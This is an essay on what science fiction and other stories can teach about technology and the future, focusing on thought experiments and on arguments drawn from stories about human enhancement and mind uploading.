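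A greater danger is that she will give the new explanation 40% because the woman in the story was so memorable. One of Wei Dai's readers thought *Nineteen Eighty-Four* had given him a wonderfully useful perspective, but later decided it had made him too paranoid. A commenter on Flint's post argued that the mere mention of a hypothesis is slight evidence for it. That is reasonable when a doctor mentions a diagnosis, because doctors usually have grounds for doing so. Novelists also mention things because they make good plots, so a mention in a novel should count for much less.

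A story can also give a reader a concept instead of a hypothesis. Another of Wei Dai's readers got the idea of an efficient, goal-directed agent from the T-1000, the shape-changing robot in *Terminator 2*, and thought it had later helped him understand optimisation processes that are nothing like people. He also saw that the film was a poor guide to how such an agent would behave. A real T-1000 would have killed its target as soon as it had a clear view of him, and its makers could have sent a nuclear bomb instead.

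### Would direct analysis do better?

Wei Dai's strongest critic argued that people shouldn't look for hypotheses in fiction at all. Someone who wants to know what could happen should work on that question directly, whereas a novelist looks for a barely plausible setting that would make an entertaining story within the limits of the genre. The critic contrasted *The Terminator* with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because that is its only goal. The paperclip maximiser came from thinking about what goals an AI could have, and it is a much better starting point than the film's armed robot.

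The other person in this exchange conceded, but pointed out that most people would never have come across some ideas about the future if they had had to wait for serious studies. An hour of analysis probably does produce better hypotheses than an hour of plotting a story, but most people don't spend the hour on analysis. Harms has met many people without technical training who read all of *AI 2027*, a long narrative forecast, but would never have been motivated to read a technical paper half as long.

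He also describes how, in 1983, Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film about a teenager who breaks into a military computer and almost starts a world war. Reagan ordered a review of national security, which found that the problem was "much worse than you think". The film led Reagan to ask a question that the review then answered with evidence. An official could have, and perhaps should have, asked the same question without the film.

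Vinge used both fiction and direct argument. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a version of his essay on superhuman intelligence, argued that a Singularity was coming and compared the change to the rise of human life on Earth. It appeared a year after his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. The essay is more useful to someone deciding whether to believe in a Singularity, because it contains claims to check, but a person who hadn't heard of the idea might have been more likely to pick up the novel.

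An idea from a storyteller can also be quick to test. In *Vernor Vinge, who coined the term Technological Singularity* (2024), a discussion held after his death, an admirer recalled a talk from about 2009. Vinge had become interested in treating fantasy subjects such as demonology as hard science fiction, and he suggested a way to tell good superhuman beings from bad ones. The bad ones draw people ever deeper into their influence, while the good ones send people away better off than before. After one conversation with a friend, a reader became less sure of this principle, because children entangle themselves in their parents' lives, and lovers in each other's, and the reader didn't think either evil. The principle may still be useful, but it needs amending.

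### What detail adds to an imagined case

A reader's reaction to a story is evidence about the reader, even though the story's events never happened. The essay *Learning from counterfactuals* gives the example of a *Doctor Who* scene in which Vincent van Gogh travels to 2010 and hears a museum curator praise his work. Its author was moved, and concluded that other people's feelings are a better guide to the worth of one's work than one's own occasional despair. A commenter warned that if a novelist shows X leading to something readers love, they may come to favour X, though they have only the novelist's word that X leads to it. So someone moved by a novel in which uploading reunites a family has learned that they care about families staying together, but not whether uploading would help.

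Philosophers use reactions of this kind to test principles. Uckelman (2024), in *Fiction Writing as Philosophical Methodology*, gives a general form for such tests, taken from the philosopher Sören Häggqvist. Let $C$ be the imagined case, $T$ the theory under test, and $W$ something the theory implies about the case. The arrow $\Box\!\!\to$ means "if this were so, that would be so", and $\Diamond C$ means that the case is possible:

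$$
\begin{aligned}
&\Diamond C\\
&T \supset (C \mathrel{\Box\!\!\to} W)\\
&C \mathrel{\Box\!\!\to} \neg W\\
&\therefore\ \neg T
\end{aligned}
$$

The duplication argument from *Mindscan* fits this form. $C$ is the case in which the customer and the android exist side by side, $T$ is the theory that a person is just a pattern, and $W$ is the claim that the two are one person. Wiley's point about the chess game on two boards could be used to challenge the second line, and the third line relies on the reader's judgement.

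De Smedt and De Cruz think that such short cases leave out too much. In their view, philosophers and science fiction writers both draw on the ability to imagine the future and how things might have gone otherwise, but fiction adds two things. The first is detail. People who imagine the distant future tend to think in the abstract and to overestimate how good or bad an event would be, because they ignore the circumstances around it. In Joe Haldeman's novel *The Forever War* (1974), soldiers spend a few months fighting in space while centuries pass on Earth, and each time they return, food prices, medicine, sexual customs and the language have changed further. A philosopher who simply supposed that a soldier returns after several centuries would probably not have thought of details like food prices.

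Fiction can also absorb its readers, which the psychologist Richard Gerrig calls transportation. De Smedt and De Cruz compare the trolley problem, in which one can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one person, with "33", an episode of the television series *Battlestar Galactica*. The last humans are fleeing from the Cylons, machines that have killed almost everyone else. Every time the fleet jumps to a new position, the Cylons find it 33 minutes later. The leaders suspect that a passenger ship carrying 1,345 people is giving away their position, so they have it destroyed. The pursuit stops, and 47,973 people live. The president keeps a piece of paper with the ship's name on her desk. Most readers of the trolley problem say that one should divert the trolley, and feel very little. De Smedt and De Cruz argue that viewers of "33" understand better what it would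 mean to act on the principle of saving the greater number.

David John Baker, a philosopher who also writes science fiction, told them something similar about personal identity. He said that the philosopher Derek Parfit's cases of people who divide in two are shocking at first, but readers don't necessarily imagine themselves in them. In John Varley's novel *The Ophiuchi Hotline*, the reader follows a woman who is duplicated repeatedly and feels guilty for her duplicates' crimes. A short case can miss that guilt, because philosophers can argue at length over which duplicate is the original without asking whether one would feel responsible for what another had done.

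The empirical support for fiction's superiority is thinner. De Smedt and De Cruz cite an experiment in which people who had read fiction were less inclined to agree with statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain" than people who had read non-fiction of similar length and difficulty. This tolerance of uncertainty may make them more open to unfamiliar views, but it doesn't show that they judge the views any better. They also say that their interviews confirmed their hypothesis, but they interviewed only philosophers who had published science fiction or fantasy, and such people were unlikely to think fiction philosophically useless.

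### What detail takes away

De Smedt and De Cruz make unusual use of an experiment by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman. In 2012 they presented professional philosophers with three ways to save five people by sacrificing one: flipping a switch that diverts a trolley, pulling a lever that drops a person in its path, and pushing a person with a heavy backpack in front of it. Philosophers who read about dropping or pushing before the switch were more likely than those who read about the switch first to judge the cases equivalent and to reject the doctrine of double effect, which permits some actions with a good result and an unavoidable, unintended bad side effect. In 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman reported that the order effect persisted despite expertise, training and active reflection.

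Most commentators see this as a problem for philosophy that relies on imaginary cases. The order doesn't change the content of the three cases, so at least some of the philosophers' answers depended on something irrelevant. De Smedt and De Cruz suggest instead that sensitivity to context may be philosophically important, because people always think in some setting. They would restore the apparently irrelevant details and compare judgements of the bare case with judgements of the full story.

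But if the order of three short cases can sway an ethicist, the order of forty scenes can probably sway a reader. A novelist decides whom readers meet first, whose thoughts they hear, and how much they know when the choice comes. Nothing in the experiment suggests that more detail would have made the philosophers' judgments more consistent, and it gives at least as much reason to distrust long cases as short ones.

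A story also makes it harder to find out what caused a judgement. "33" differs from the trolley problem in many ways besides its emotional power. The leaders only suspect the ship, everyone in the fleet may die, and the decision turns out to have worked. Nobody knows whether the passengers are still on board, since the Cylons may have removed them. In the original script, the pilots sent to destroy the ship saw people inside, but the network objected, and the broadcast version shows only ambiguous movement behind the portholes. So a viewer who approves of the decision might believe that saving the greater number is right, or that the ship was probably empty. By the ordinary standards of experimental design, comparing the episode with the trolley problem can't show which belief explains the approval. The philosopher Lukas Meier has applied these standards to imaginary cases of personal identity.

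An author can also remove a difficulty by choosing the setting. De Smedt and De Cruz discuss Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), in which an almost lawless society on the Moon works rather well. Libertarians want governments to interfere with personal liberty as little as possible. One problem for them is that today's distribution of wealth results partly from past slavery, looting and feudalism, and nobody can say exactly who is owed what. The problem hardly comes up in Heinlein's society, which began recently with convicts who all arrived on an equal footing. A reader who finishes the novel more sympathetic to libertarianism may have responded to libertarian principles or to the society's unusually equal start.

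These objections apply mainly to stories used as tests. They matter less when the aim is to find consequences philosophers have overlooked, because once someone has noticed a consequence, it can be examined without the story. After reading Varley, a philosopher can write a three-sentence case about guilt between duplicates, vary one feature at a time, and see which one changes people's answers. Schwitzgebel gave similarly mixed advice about emotion in an interview with De Smedt and De Cruz. He said that a film with the protagonist on the trolley tracks might bring out thoughts that a short scenario wouldn't, but that he doesn't want philosophy to rest wholly on such reactions and that one sometimes has to be colder.

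Some questions are easier to consider without the detail a story adds. In Frank Jackson's thought experiment, Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows all the science of colour, and the question is whether she learns anything when she first sees red. De Smedt and De Cruz point out that a normal reader would first pity her isolation, and that someone just released from such a place would have more urgent interests than red. Both points are right, but neither affects whether she learns something. A novel about Mary would teach readers a good deal about loneliness and might well distract them from Jackson's question.

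### Knowledge, understanding and being fictional

Philosophers of literature disagree about what readers gain from fiction. Green's survey of the debate, *Fiction and Epistemic Value* (2022), separates cognitivists, who think fiction can give knowledge, from neo-cognitivists, who emphasise understanding. It also distinguishes authors who tell readers something from authors who show it. A novelist might tell readers how neurons signal to one another, or show them how a marriage could go after one spouse is duplicated.

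Stokke (2025), in *Fiction as a defeater*, argues that we never learn from statements in fiction the way we learn from ordinary testimony. Hilary Mantel's novel *Wolf Hall* correctly gives the name of Thomas Cromwell's father as Walter, which Mantel got from the historical record. But a reader who knows only that the book is a novel about Cromwell isn't justified in believing this, because novelists sometimes give historical figures different parents, and one novel even makes Abraham Lincoln a vampire hunter. In Stokke's view, a statement's appearance in fiction cancels the reader's justification for believing it unless other evidence restores it, such as the knowledge that Mantel's novel is realistic. With ordinary testimony, being told something is not in itself a reason to doubt it.

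A writer on the philosophy blog Aesthetics for Birds is less strict. He says that everyone "except for Plato" agrees that people can gain knowledge from fiction, and that a work can serve as testimony about the real world by relying on assumptions, which vary by genre, about how closely its world resembles ours. The two views are similar because both require the reader to know what kind of book it is, which Stokke counts as the extra evidence. Science fiction is a hard case for both. Readers of a realistic historical novel can expect the dates to be right, but readers of a novel about uploading can't tell from the genre alone whether a sentence about memory comes from neuroscience or is part of the premise.

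Plumer (2020), in *Is There Such a Thing as Literary Cognition?*, asks whether fiction can give knowledge partly because it is fictional. He finds this more interesting than the claim that people can learn from novels, which he considers trivial because science fiction contains science and historical novels contain history. He doubts that being fictional contributes in most of the usual examples. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum credits Dickens's *Hard Times* with making readers recognise the inner lives of factory workers, but a well-written biography could do the same. Primo Levi's account of surviving a Nazi camp may draw more sympathy from readers because they know it happened.

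Plumer thinks fiction has a better chance when it works like an argument from a supposition. His example is the philosopher Mitchell Green's reading of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. On this reading, if a society organised itself entirely around pleasure, its people would lose freedom of thought and expression and the ability to reflect critically. Life there would be intolerable to anyone who still had them. So hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise pleasure, is wrong about how to achieve happiness. Plumer objects that, for all we know, such a society might have existed, and the argument would be just as good. If so, the argument doesn't depend on the novel being fictional.

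A more serious weakness of the argument is that people in *Brave New World* lose freedom of thought because Huxley wrote it that way. A utilitarian can reply that if a society really wanted its members to be happy, it would let them think freely, since many people enjoy doing so. Huxley's vivid account of how people could have pleasure without freedom gives readers a hypothesis, as Vinge gave Wei Dai one. Whether a society that pursued pleasure would lose its freedom is a question for psychology and political science.

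Plumer thinks fiction does best when it draws attention to possibilities that aren't actual but help us understand what is. Ursula Le Guin's *The Left Hand of Darkness* describes people who regularly change sex, and no existing science studies what such a life would be like. But Plumer cautions that Le Guin's people may have traits that human nature rules out, in which case we can't sensibly suppose that *we* live as they do. The same caution applies to enhancement, since a novel about a mind that never forgets or tires may describe a possible being that no human reader could become.

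His test is strict, and Wei Dai's readers don't need to pass it, because a hypothesis about uploads is just as useful if they got it from an essay. But the test separates what a story contributes as fiction from what any clear statement of the same supposition would contribute. Plumer finds that the difference is small for many of the usual examples.

Neo-cognitivists can answer that they claim fiction deepens understanding, not that it supplies new facts. A reader of Varley might already know that duplicates would raise problems of responsibility, and come to understand how those problems would feel to someone facing them. This is plausible when the experience resembles one that people have had, such as guilt for a relative's crime. When the experience is entirely new, a reader can't tell real understanding from a convincing imitation. Readers can check a novel about prison against prisoners'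 memoirs, but there are no memoirs by uploads to compare with a novel about uploading.

### Writing as a method

Most of this debate concerns finished stories and their readers. Uckelman argues that philosophers should also write stories, and that writing them is a philosophical method. A philosophy paper typically sets out a problem, argues towards a conclusion and deals with objections. A short story has a similar structure. Its characters need to resolve something, the protagonists act, the antagonists get in their way, and the story reaches a resolution. Each character's desires and beliefs serve as premises, and a good writer can explain why every action follows from them. An antagonist's premises lead to a conclusion that the protagonist can't accept.

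In one of her examples, a case of enhancement, people keep much of their memory in external storage, and free wifi is as widely available as food and water. Someone then moves to a place without wifi. How do they communicate and find their way? A philosopher could answer in a paper about whether minds extend beyond the skull, but would have to defend the starting assumptions and might never get past them. A storyteller can stipulate those assumptions and go straight to the consequences, but also has to work out what the consequences mean for particular people, their relationships and their language.

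A writer may learn something by writing a story that a reader doesn't learn by reading it. Jack Vance could publish *The Languages of Pao* almost without examples of its languages, but if he had tried to write long conversations in them, he would have found out how hard it is to build a language that turns its speakers into warriors. Uckelman makes the same point about political philosophy, where one can theorise about fair institutions for a long time without facing the practical problems that appear as soon as one describes a society that has them.

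Her comparison between plots and arguments is only partly right. Showing that an action makes sense given a character's motives is like showing that a conclusion follows from its premises, but it doesn't show that the premises are true. A paper's conclusion is also supposed to depend on which argument is better, whereas the author of a story decides who wins. An antagonist who wants to ban memory implants might have excellent reasons and still lose because the hero wins a gunfight. A critic couldn't refute that outcome by identifying a false premise, as they could with a paper's conclusion.

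Uckelman considers the related objection that nobody should trust knowledge drawn from false starting points. She replies that writing a story can help philosophers as diagrams help mathematicians, who may need them to find a proof and then leave them out of the published version. This means that the philosopher still has to set out the argument in a paper. Her claim is modest and convincing, and it fits her conclusion that the method probably doesn't yield knowledge people couldn't get another way.

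She also replies, more boldly, that human nature stays the same in an invented world, so what a writer discovers about how people would respond there applies to the real one. That is reasonable for the person without wifi, who has lost a tool but still has an ordinary human mind. It is much less reasonable for a character who has removed her capacity for boredom or rewritten what she wants, because the writer has to use human nature to work out what the character would do next, and the story's premise has changed that nature.

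## Stories of enhanced minds in the debate on human enhancement

The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush on subjects such as cloning, spent a session of its first meeting, on 17 January 2002, discussing Nathaniel Hawthorne's short story "The Birth-Mark" (1843). The chairman, the bioethicist Leon Kass, had asked the members to read it. Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) comes up even more often in arguments about altering human beings. *The Use and Misuse of Brave New World in the CRISPR Debate* (So, 2019) reports allusions to the novel in more than 500 academic articles about CRISPR, a technique for editing genes.

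Arguments from stories of enhanced minds combine premises that need different kinds of support. *Stipulated* premises are true in the story because the author made them so, and readers cannot sensibly deny them. Observations of the real world can count for or against *empirical* premises, while *evaluative* premises concern what is good or worth having. A reader who has just granted the stipulated premises may not notice that the argument also needs an empirical one, for which the story offers little or no evidence.

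### "The Birth-Mark"

Hawthorne's Aylmer is a man of science whose wife, Georgiana, has a small red mark in the shape of a hand on her left cheek. Her earlier admirers found it charming, but Aylmer can't bear it, and she comes to hate it even more than he does. He dreams of cutting it out and finding that it reaches her heart. She drinks a potion he has made, the mark fades, and she dies. The usual argument from the story is that perfecting a person destroys her:

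1. Nobody can remove Georgiana's birthmark without killing her. *(Stipulated)*
2. Human imperfection in general is like the birthmark, so nobody can remove it and leave the person alive. *(Empirical)*
3. It is worse to destroy a person than to leave her imperfect. *(Evaluative)*
4. Therefore, we should not try to perfect people.

Hardly anyone would dispute the evaluative premise, so the argument depends on whether imperfection in general is like the birthmark. Kass defended that claim at the end of the discussion transcribed in the President's Council on Bioethics' *Science and the Pursuit of Perfection* (2002). He said that a birthmark comes with birth and that in Hawthorne's story it is a sign of mortality. In his view, to want it gone is to want "a mortal being not to be", so Aylmer was bound to kill his wife.

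This makes the claim true by definition, and I don't think the definition works.

If a treatment stopped Georgiana from ageing, she might still exist even though she was no longer mortal, just as a sick man still exists after he recovers. For his argument to work, Kass would have to show that mortality is part of what makes her who she is. Even then, it would count only against attempts to abolish death. Daniel Foster, a physician on the Council, said that most scientists he knew had no such ambition, but another member, William Hurlbut, quoted the head of a genomics company as saying, "The real goal is to keep people alive forever."

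Other members made more progress by changing the story. The political philosopher Michael Sandel argued that if the birthmark is trivial, going to mad lengths to remove it is repulsive, but the case doesn't test whether people should accept what nature gives them. He asked whether treatment would be as repulsive if one of Georgiana's legs had been much shorter than the other, or if she had needed her teeth straightened and the only method was a sorcerer's potion. James Q. Wilson, a political scientist whose daughter was born with a birthmark, said it would, because Aylmer had not tested his potion on animals or on anyone else, but a good clinical trial would answer that objection.

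Stephen Carter, a law professor, changed the ending so that Georgiana leaps up cured and dances a jig. He thought Aylmer's obsessive control over her would be just as repulsive. If Carter is right, the best objection to Aylmer doesn't depend on Georgiana's death. But it also doesn't apply to a woman who decides for herself, without a husband who shudders at her face, to have a birthmark removed.

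The theologian Gilbert Meilaender then asked how anyone could know in advance that Georgiana would die and not dance. The story offers a clue in a passage that Rebecca Dresser, another member, had already read aloud. Georgiana looks through Aylmer's records of his experiments and finds that "his most splendid successes were almost invariably failures" compared with what he was aiming at. Those failures are a good reason to distrust Aylmer, but not to distrust a chemist with a better record.

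Kass's choice of reading annoyed some defenders of biotechnology. Reason's *Birthmarks and Bioethics* suggested that the conversation would have been far more interesting if Hawthorne had written "The Harelip", "The Club Foot" and "The Juvenile Diabetic", about how science has gradually improved lives. The Washington Examiner's *Kass Warfare* described "The Birth-Mark" as a creative summary of Kass's own critique. If he chose the story because it matched his view, the match adds no support for that view. The same would be true of Reason's three stories, but the fact that insulin keeps diabetics alive is independent evidence that science has improved lives.

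The ethicist William May, who opened the discussion, drew no conclusions about policy from Hawthorne's story. "Novelists do not bake bread or write legislation," he said. The couple in the story led him to think about parents, who have to accept a child as he is and also encourage him to do better. May's view, which anyone can compare with families they know, was that parents who only accept a child end up neglecting him, and those who only try to improve him end up rejecting him.

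Wilson also brought Aylmer up to date, giving him a university post, a consultancy with a gene technology company and results from animal trials. This Aylmer offers to reduce the chance that an unborn child will have a birthmark, or one leg shorter than the other, or to raise the chance that the child will be able to dunk a basketball from outside the free-throw line. Wilson expected the public to want the first two treatments, but thought that improving abilities raised an entirely different question. Hawthorne's story is little help with that question, because his Aylmer never tries to make Georgiana more capable.

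### *Brave New World*

Aylmer's treatment kills his patient, whereas the technology in Huxley's novel does what its owners want. Centuries from now, a World State grows its citizens in bottles, divides them into five castes and conditions them to like the lives it has assigned them. A drug called soma deals with any unhappiness that remains. Kass (2000), in *Aldous Huxley*, argues that these people have escaped war, anxiety and grief at the cost of art, science, family and friendship. His argument runs roughly as follows:

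1. The citizens of the World State are content, and they have no art, science, families or deep attachments. *(Stipulated)*
2. If we use biotechnology to make ourselves content, we will lose these things too. *(Empirical)*
3. A contented life without them is worse than a troubled life with them. *(Evaluative)*
4. Therefore, we should not use biotechnology in this way.

*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) agrees that the characters in Huxley's *Brave New World* lead undignified lives but denies that their condition shows where enhancement leads. Kass had written elsewhere that mediocrity, drug-induced contentment and "souls without loves and longings" were the inevitable results of a technical mastery of human nature. Bostrom argues that this prediction is unsupported and that such results are not inevitable. He reads the novel as a tragedy about crippling people's abilities,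 not enhancing them, because its totalitarian, caste-bound World State deliberately impairs most of its citizens. To protect against such a world, he would let individuals decide which enhancements to use and defend that freedom against would-be World Controllers.

The novel supports this reading. As So describes, technicians stunt the embryos of the lowest caste with toxins and too little oxygen. The upper castes are cleverer mainly because the state has damaged the others. The novel is also a poor match for the fear of "designer babies" made to suit their parents' tastes, since its citizens have no parents, but according to So, writers cite it against designer babies anyway.

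Kass had already answered the point about coercion. He accepts that freedom is the main thing people in the novel lose to engineered perfection, but argues that people could freely choose the same condition, because the technology would offer what they most want, including comfort, pleasure and peace of mind. "No need for World Controllers," he writes, and he tells anyone who requires evidence to "just look around".

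This answer may be right, but it loses most of the support that Huxley's novel gave Kass. The characters lack deep attachments because the state damaged many of them before birth and trained all of them from infancy. Without the state, the story no longer explains why people would lose these attachments, so Kass needs a different cause and some evidence for it. Taking soma comes closest to a free choice, since people do it gladly, but the state has taught them to want it.

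*Beyond Therapy* (2003), a report by the President's Council on Bioethics, describes causes that could operate in a free society. If most children took a drug to improve their memories, people might regard parents who refused it as neglectful. Individually reasonable choices might also leave everyone worse off, as when each herder adds another cow to a shared pasture. These are serious replies to Bostrom, because freedom from government control doesn't prevent either problem. He accepts that some people would use enhancements to degrade themselves, and recommends education and persuasion instead of a ban, but neither would much help a parent whose child is competing with thirty enhanced classmates.

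The report also credits Huxley with suggesting that the desire for excellence fades when technology makes contentment easy. That is an empirical claim, and the Council treated it carefully, saying that it was pointing to possible hazards and "not making predictions". Huxley's novel can support a warning of that kind, but Kass's word "inevitable" would need evidence from outside the novel.

On the evaluative premise, the Council observed that few people would want to live in Huxley's world, even as an alpha, a member of the privileged caste. That is probably true, but an alpha would be just as unwilling to swap places with us. Our refusal shows that we value art and families more than untroubled contentment, but not that alphas are missing anything they would want. Someone who thinks a life goes well if the person living it is satisfied will say that alphas are missing nothing.

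Kass also treats the novel as a forecast when he writes that Huxley "saw it coming" and knew what it meant. But Huxley himself favoured selective breeding. According to So, he belonged to the Eugenic Education Society, and two years after *Brave New World* he argued that England needed compulsory sterilisation to avoid becoming a nation of "half-wits". He later worried that falling intelligence might itself lead to totalitarianism. In his utopian novel *Island* (1962), grateful married couples use sperm from men with high IQs. His views on eugenics don't make his fears about contentment wrong, but they mean that admiring his foresight is no reason to oppose choosing children's traits.

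According to So, bioethicists should read more widely, partly because Huxley leaves out unintended side effects. In Paolo Bacigalupi's *The Windup Girl* (2009), for instance, the title character overheats because her designers gave her tiny pores to make her skin look better.

### *Flowers for Algernon*

Daniel Keyes published *Flowers for Algernon* as a short story in 1959 and as a novel in 1966. In the novel, Charlie Gordon, who has an IQ of 68 and works in a bakery, has an operation that has already made a mouse called Algernon very clever. Within months Charlie is a genius. He realises that the workmates he thought were his friends had been laughing at him, and they now want him gone. He also outgrows Alice, the teacher he loves. Then Algernon declines and dies, and Charlie works out that he will lose his intelligence too, which he does.

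1. An operation makes Charlie a genius and cuts him off from the people around him, and then its effects wear off. *(Stipulated)*
2. A large rise in intelligence would isolate real people too. *(Empirical)*
3. Gaining great intelligence and losing it is worse than never having had it. *(Evaluative)*
4. Therefore, people should not have such an operation.

Charlie is isolated largely because he is the only human patient. A thousand people who had the operation together would have one another to talk to, and people whose intelligence rose over twenty years would have time to adjust. He was also fairly isolated before the operation, though he didn't know it. Whether the operation made him lonelier depends on how much the friendship of people who mocked him was worth.

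Keyes doesn't clearly endorse the view that losing intelligence is worse than never having gained it. At his most intelligent, Charlie dreads the loss. In his last reports, when he can again no longer spell, he writes that he is glad he had the chance to be smart and is grateful for what he saw. He isn't an ideal judge at either point, because at first he hasn't yet lived through the loss and by the end he can't remember much of what he lost.

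The story has had some influence as a source of hypotheses. *Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996) takes its name from the story and proposes a general principle: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." If a simple change made people much more intelligent without any drawback, a mutation would probably have produced it long ago and spread, because its carriers would have had more descendants. So an easy enhancement probably has a drawback. This argument relies on evolution, and its strength does not depend on Keyes's story.

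The law doesn't show that we would mind the drawbacks of an enhancement. A brain that needed more calories, or a head that made birth more dangerous, was a serious disadvantage for our ancestors but matters much less to people with supermarkets and caesarean sections. A change that is simple for a surgeon may also be very hard for a mutation to produce. Yudkowsky later attributed the idea to a reckless phase of his youth. Even if the law is true, it concerns reproduction and gives no particular reason to expect loneliness or a decline after a few months.

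No drug or brain implant has done for anyone what the operation did for Charlie, so researchers can't interview people who have been through it. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, propose studying technologies that don't exist yet by placing participants in simulations of them, varying one feature at a time and measuring what people do. They had studied driverless cars this way before the cars were on sale. Participants wanted the cars to save as many lives as possible, but preferred to buy ones that put passengers first. People might likewise approve of one enhancement policy for society and choose something else for themselves.

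A researcher could study Charlie's loss in a similar way by giving one group a tool that greatly improves their performance on a difficult task, taking it away halfway through, and comparing their mood and effort with those of a group that never had it. Losing a tool is much milder than losing one's own abilities, but the experiment would at least measure a real reaction. Asking people how they would feel in Charlie's place would be less informative. Rahwan and his co-authors point out that people struggle to predict their future emotions even in familiar situations, and warn that unfamiliar technology may make this harder. Readers who are certain that Charlie's fate would be unbearable are making the same kind of prediction.

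### "Understand"

In Ted Chiang's story "Understand" (1991), doctors give an experimental hormone to Leon Greco, who has suffered brain damage after nearly drowning. He recovers and goes on to become far more intelligent than any ordinary person. He wants to understand his own mind and to appreciate ever more complex patterns, and he has little interest in other people. He then discovers Reynolds, a patient with comparable abilities from the same treatment, who wants to save humanity from itself. They can't reconcile their plans, and Reynolds kills him. One argument from the story is this:

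1. The same hormone makes two men extraordinarily intelligent, and they pursue opposed goals. *(Stipulated)*
2. Raising the intelligence of real people would not bring their goals into agreement either. *(Empirical)*
3. Conflict between people with such abilities could do enormous harm. *(Empirical)*
4. Preventing that harm matters more than making intelligence freely available. *(Evaluative)*
5. Therefore, anyone who raises intelligence this far should also pay attention to the goals it will serve.

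Very intelligent people already disagree about what is worth doing, which is better evidence than Chiang's story that intelligence doesn't produce agreement. An optimist might reply that they would agree if they were much more intelligent. "Understand" can show at most that they wouldn't have to agree, because Chiang needed a fight for his story and had only an ordinary human mind to imagine both men with.

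Bostrom doubts that enhanced people would be as dangerous as such stories suggest. Responding to writers who feared a war between enhanced and unenhanced humans, he said that this made for "exciting science fiction" but was not necessarily the most plausible outcome. The tallest 90% of the population could in principle enslave the shortest 10%, but they don't, because a well-organised society can hold together despite such differences. He also expects enhanced people to form a continuum that overlaps with everyone else. Chiang's story has neither safeguard, because Greco and Reynolds are far more intelligent than everyone else, with nobody in between, and no police force or court can restrain them.

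Bostrom considers that extreme case separately. He says that anyone who set out to create a being capable of taking over the planet would have to ensure that it had no psychopathic tendencies and that its inclinations were humane. The doctors in "Understand" are trying to treat brain damage, so a rule for people who intend to create a superior being might not occur to them until too late. The rule also might not have prevented the killing. Greco might have failed a test for humane inclinations, but Reynolds, who wants to help humanity, would probably have passed.

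## Uploading stories and the question of survival

Leon Greco becomes a very different man in "Understand", but readers don't doubt that he is still Greco when Reynolds kills him. In a story about uploading, readers can't assume that the upload is still the original person. Chalmers separated the question of whether an upload would be conscious from the question of whether it would be the same person, and the two can have different answers. He gives the example of a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin has the same kind of conscious states, but if somebody kills Chalmers and spares the twin, Chalmers is dead. So even proof that uploads are conscious wouldn't show that anybody had survived uploading.

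Nobody is close to uploading a person. In September 2026 a team led by the Janelia Research Campus published a wiring diagram of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports that its 166,000 or so neurons make it the largest brain map to date, and that modelling the 86 billion neurons of a human brain remains out of reach. In March of that year the company Eon Systems had shown a simulated fly brain moving a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* gives the simulation's size as over 125,000 neurons. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) notes that the simulated fly walks and grooms but can't form memories, because the model's connections can't change. A person uploaded with that limitation would keep their old memories but form no new ones. Larger simulations exist,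 some approaching the scale of a human brain, but *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched* cautions that these rely on simplified biophysics.

### Replacing a brain a little at a time

The roboticist Hans Moravec described the best-known form of gradual uploading in his book *Mind Children* (1988). While the patient is awake, a robot surgeon opens the skull, scans the outermost layer of the brain and writes a program that imitates it. When the patient holds down a button, the program does the layer's work, and when they let go, the tissue takes over again. Once the patient is satisfied that they can't feel a difference, the surgeon connects the program permanently, removes the layer and starts on the next one. The patient still hasn't lost their train of thought when the last layer is gone, and the old body dies when the surgeon lifts its hand out of the empty skull.

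Chalmers uses gradual replacement to argue that an upload would be conscious. He assumes that each new part does exactly what the old one did, so the patient behaves normally throughout. Consciousness could then vanish suddenly, fade or stay. If it vanished suddenly, replacing one tiny component would have to end a full mental life, which is hard to believe. If it faded, the patient might at some stage see in black and white while sincerely insisting that the colours were as bright as ever. Chalmers finds it implausible that a person who is thinking normally could be so wrong about their own experience, so he concludes that consciousness would stay.

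People can be very wrong about their experience. Some patients with damage to the visual cortex are blind and deny it. But they walk into furniture, and Chalmers's patient never would, so the two cases are only partly alike. Someone who thinks that consciousness depends on biology can also reply that the replacement parts produce the patient's beliefs about colour, and that there may no longer be a conscious person to be mistaken.

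The button in Moravec's story can't settle whether some experience has gone missing. If the program sends the rest of the brain the same signals as the tissue did, the patient will report no difference either way, so the report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and isn't evidence for either answer. Chalmers's argument therefore has to rest on how implausible it is that the patient could be so wrong about their own experience.

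His argument about survival runs as follows, with Dave losing 1% of his brain to silicon circuits every month:

1. Each time a surgeon replaces 1% of the brain with circuits that do the same job, the person afterwards is the person who was there before.
2. If that is true of every replacement, the person after 100 months is the original Dave.
3. Therefore, Dave survives as a wholly artificial system.

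The step from single replacements to the whole series follows from the logic of identity, because if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*. A critic therefore has to find a replacement that kills Dave. But Chalmers can make each replacement as small as a single neuron, and people survive losing neurons every day.

But arguments that proceed by small steps often fail. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet removing enough of them does. A critic can say that survival is also a matter of degree, so that Dave survives each month almost completely but by the end has hardly survived at all. Chalmers answers that our bodies replace their matter over the years anyway, and that if this isn't killing us, it isn't clear why Dave's operation should be killing him slowly. That is a good reply for someone who already thinks that the material doesn't matter,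 but a biological theorist will say that Dave's brain, unlike one that renews itself naturally, is no longer a living brain.

Chalmers then argues that if Dave survives an operation that takes years, he should survive one that takes hours or minutes, and it is hard to see why an instant one would differ in principle. The argument for gradual uploading would then also support scanning a brain and destroying it. He thinks this is the best step for a pessimist to resist, by saying that the intermediate stages carry identity from one system to the next. Similarly, a ship is plausibly still the same ship after its owners replace its planks one by one, while a replica built from scratch is plausibly a new ship.

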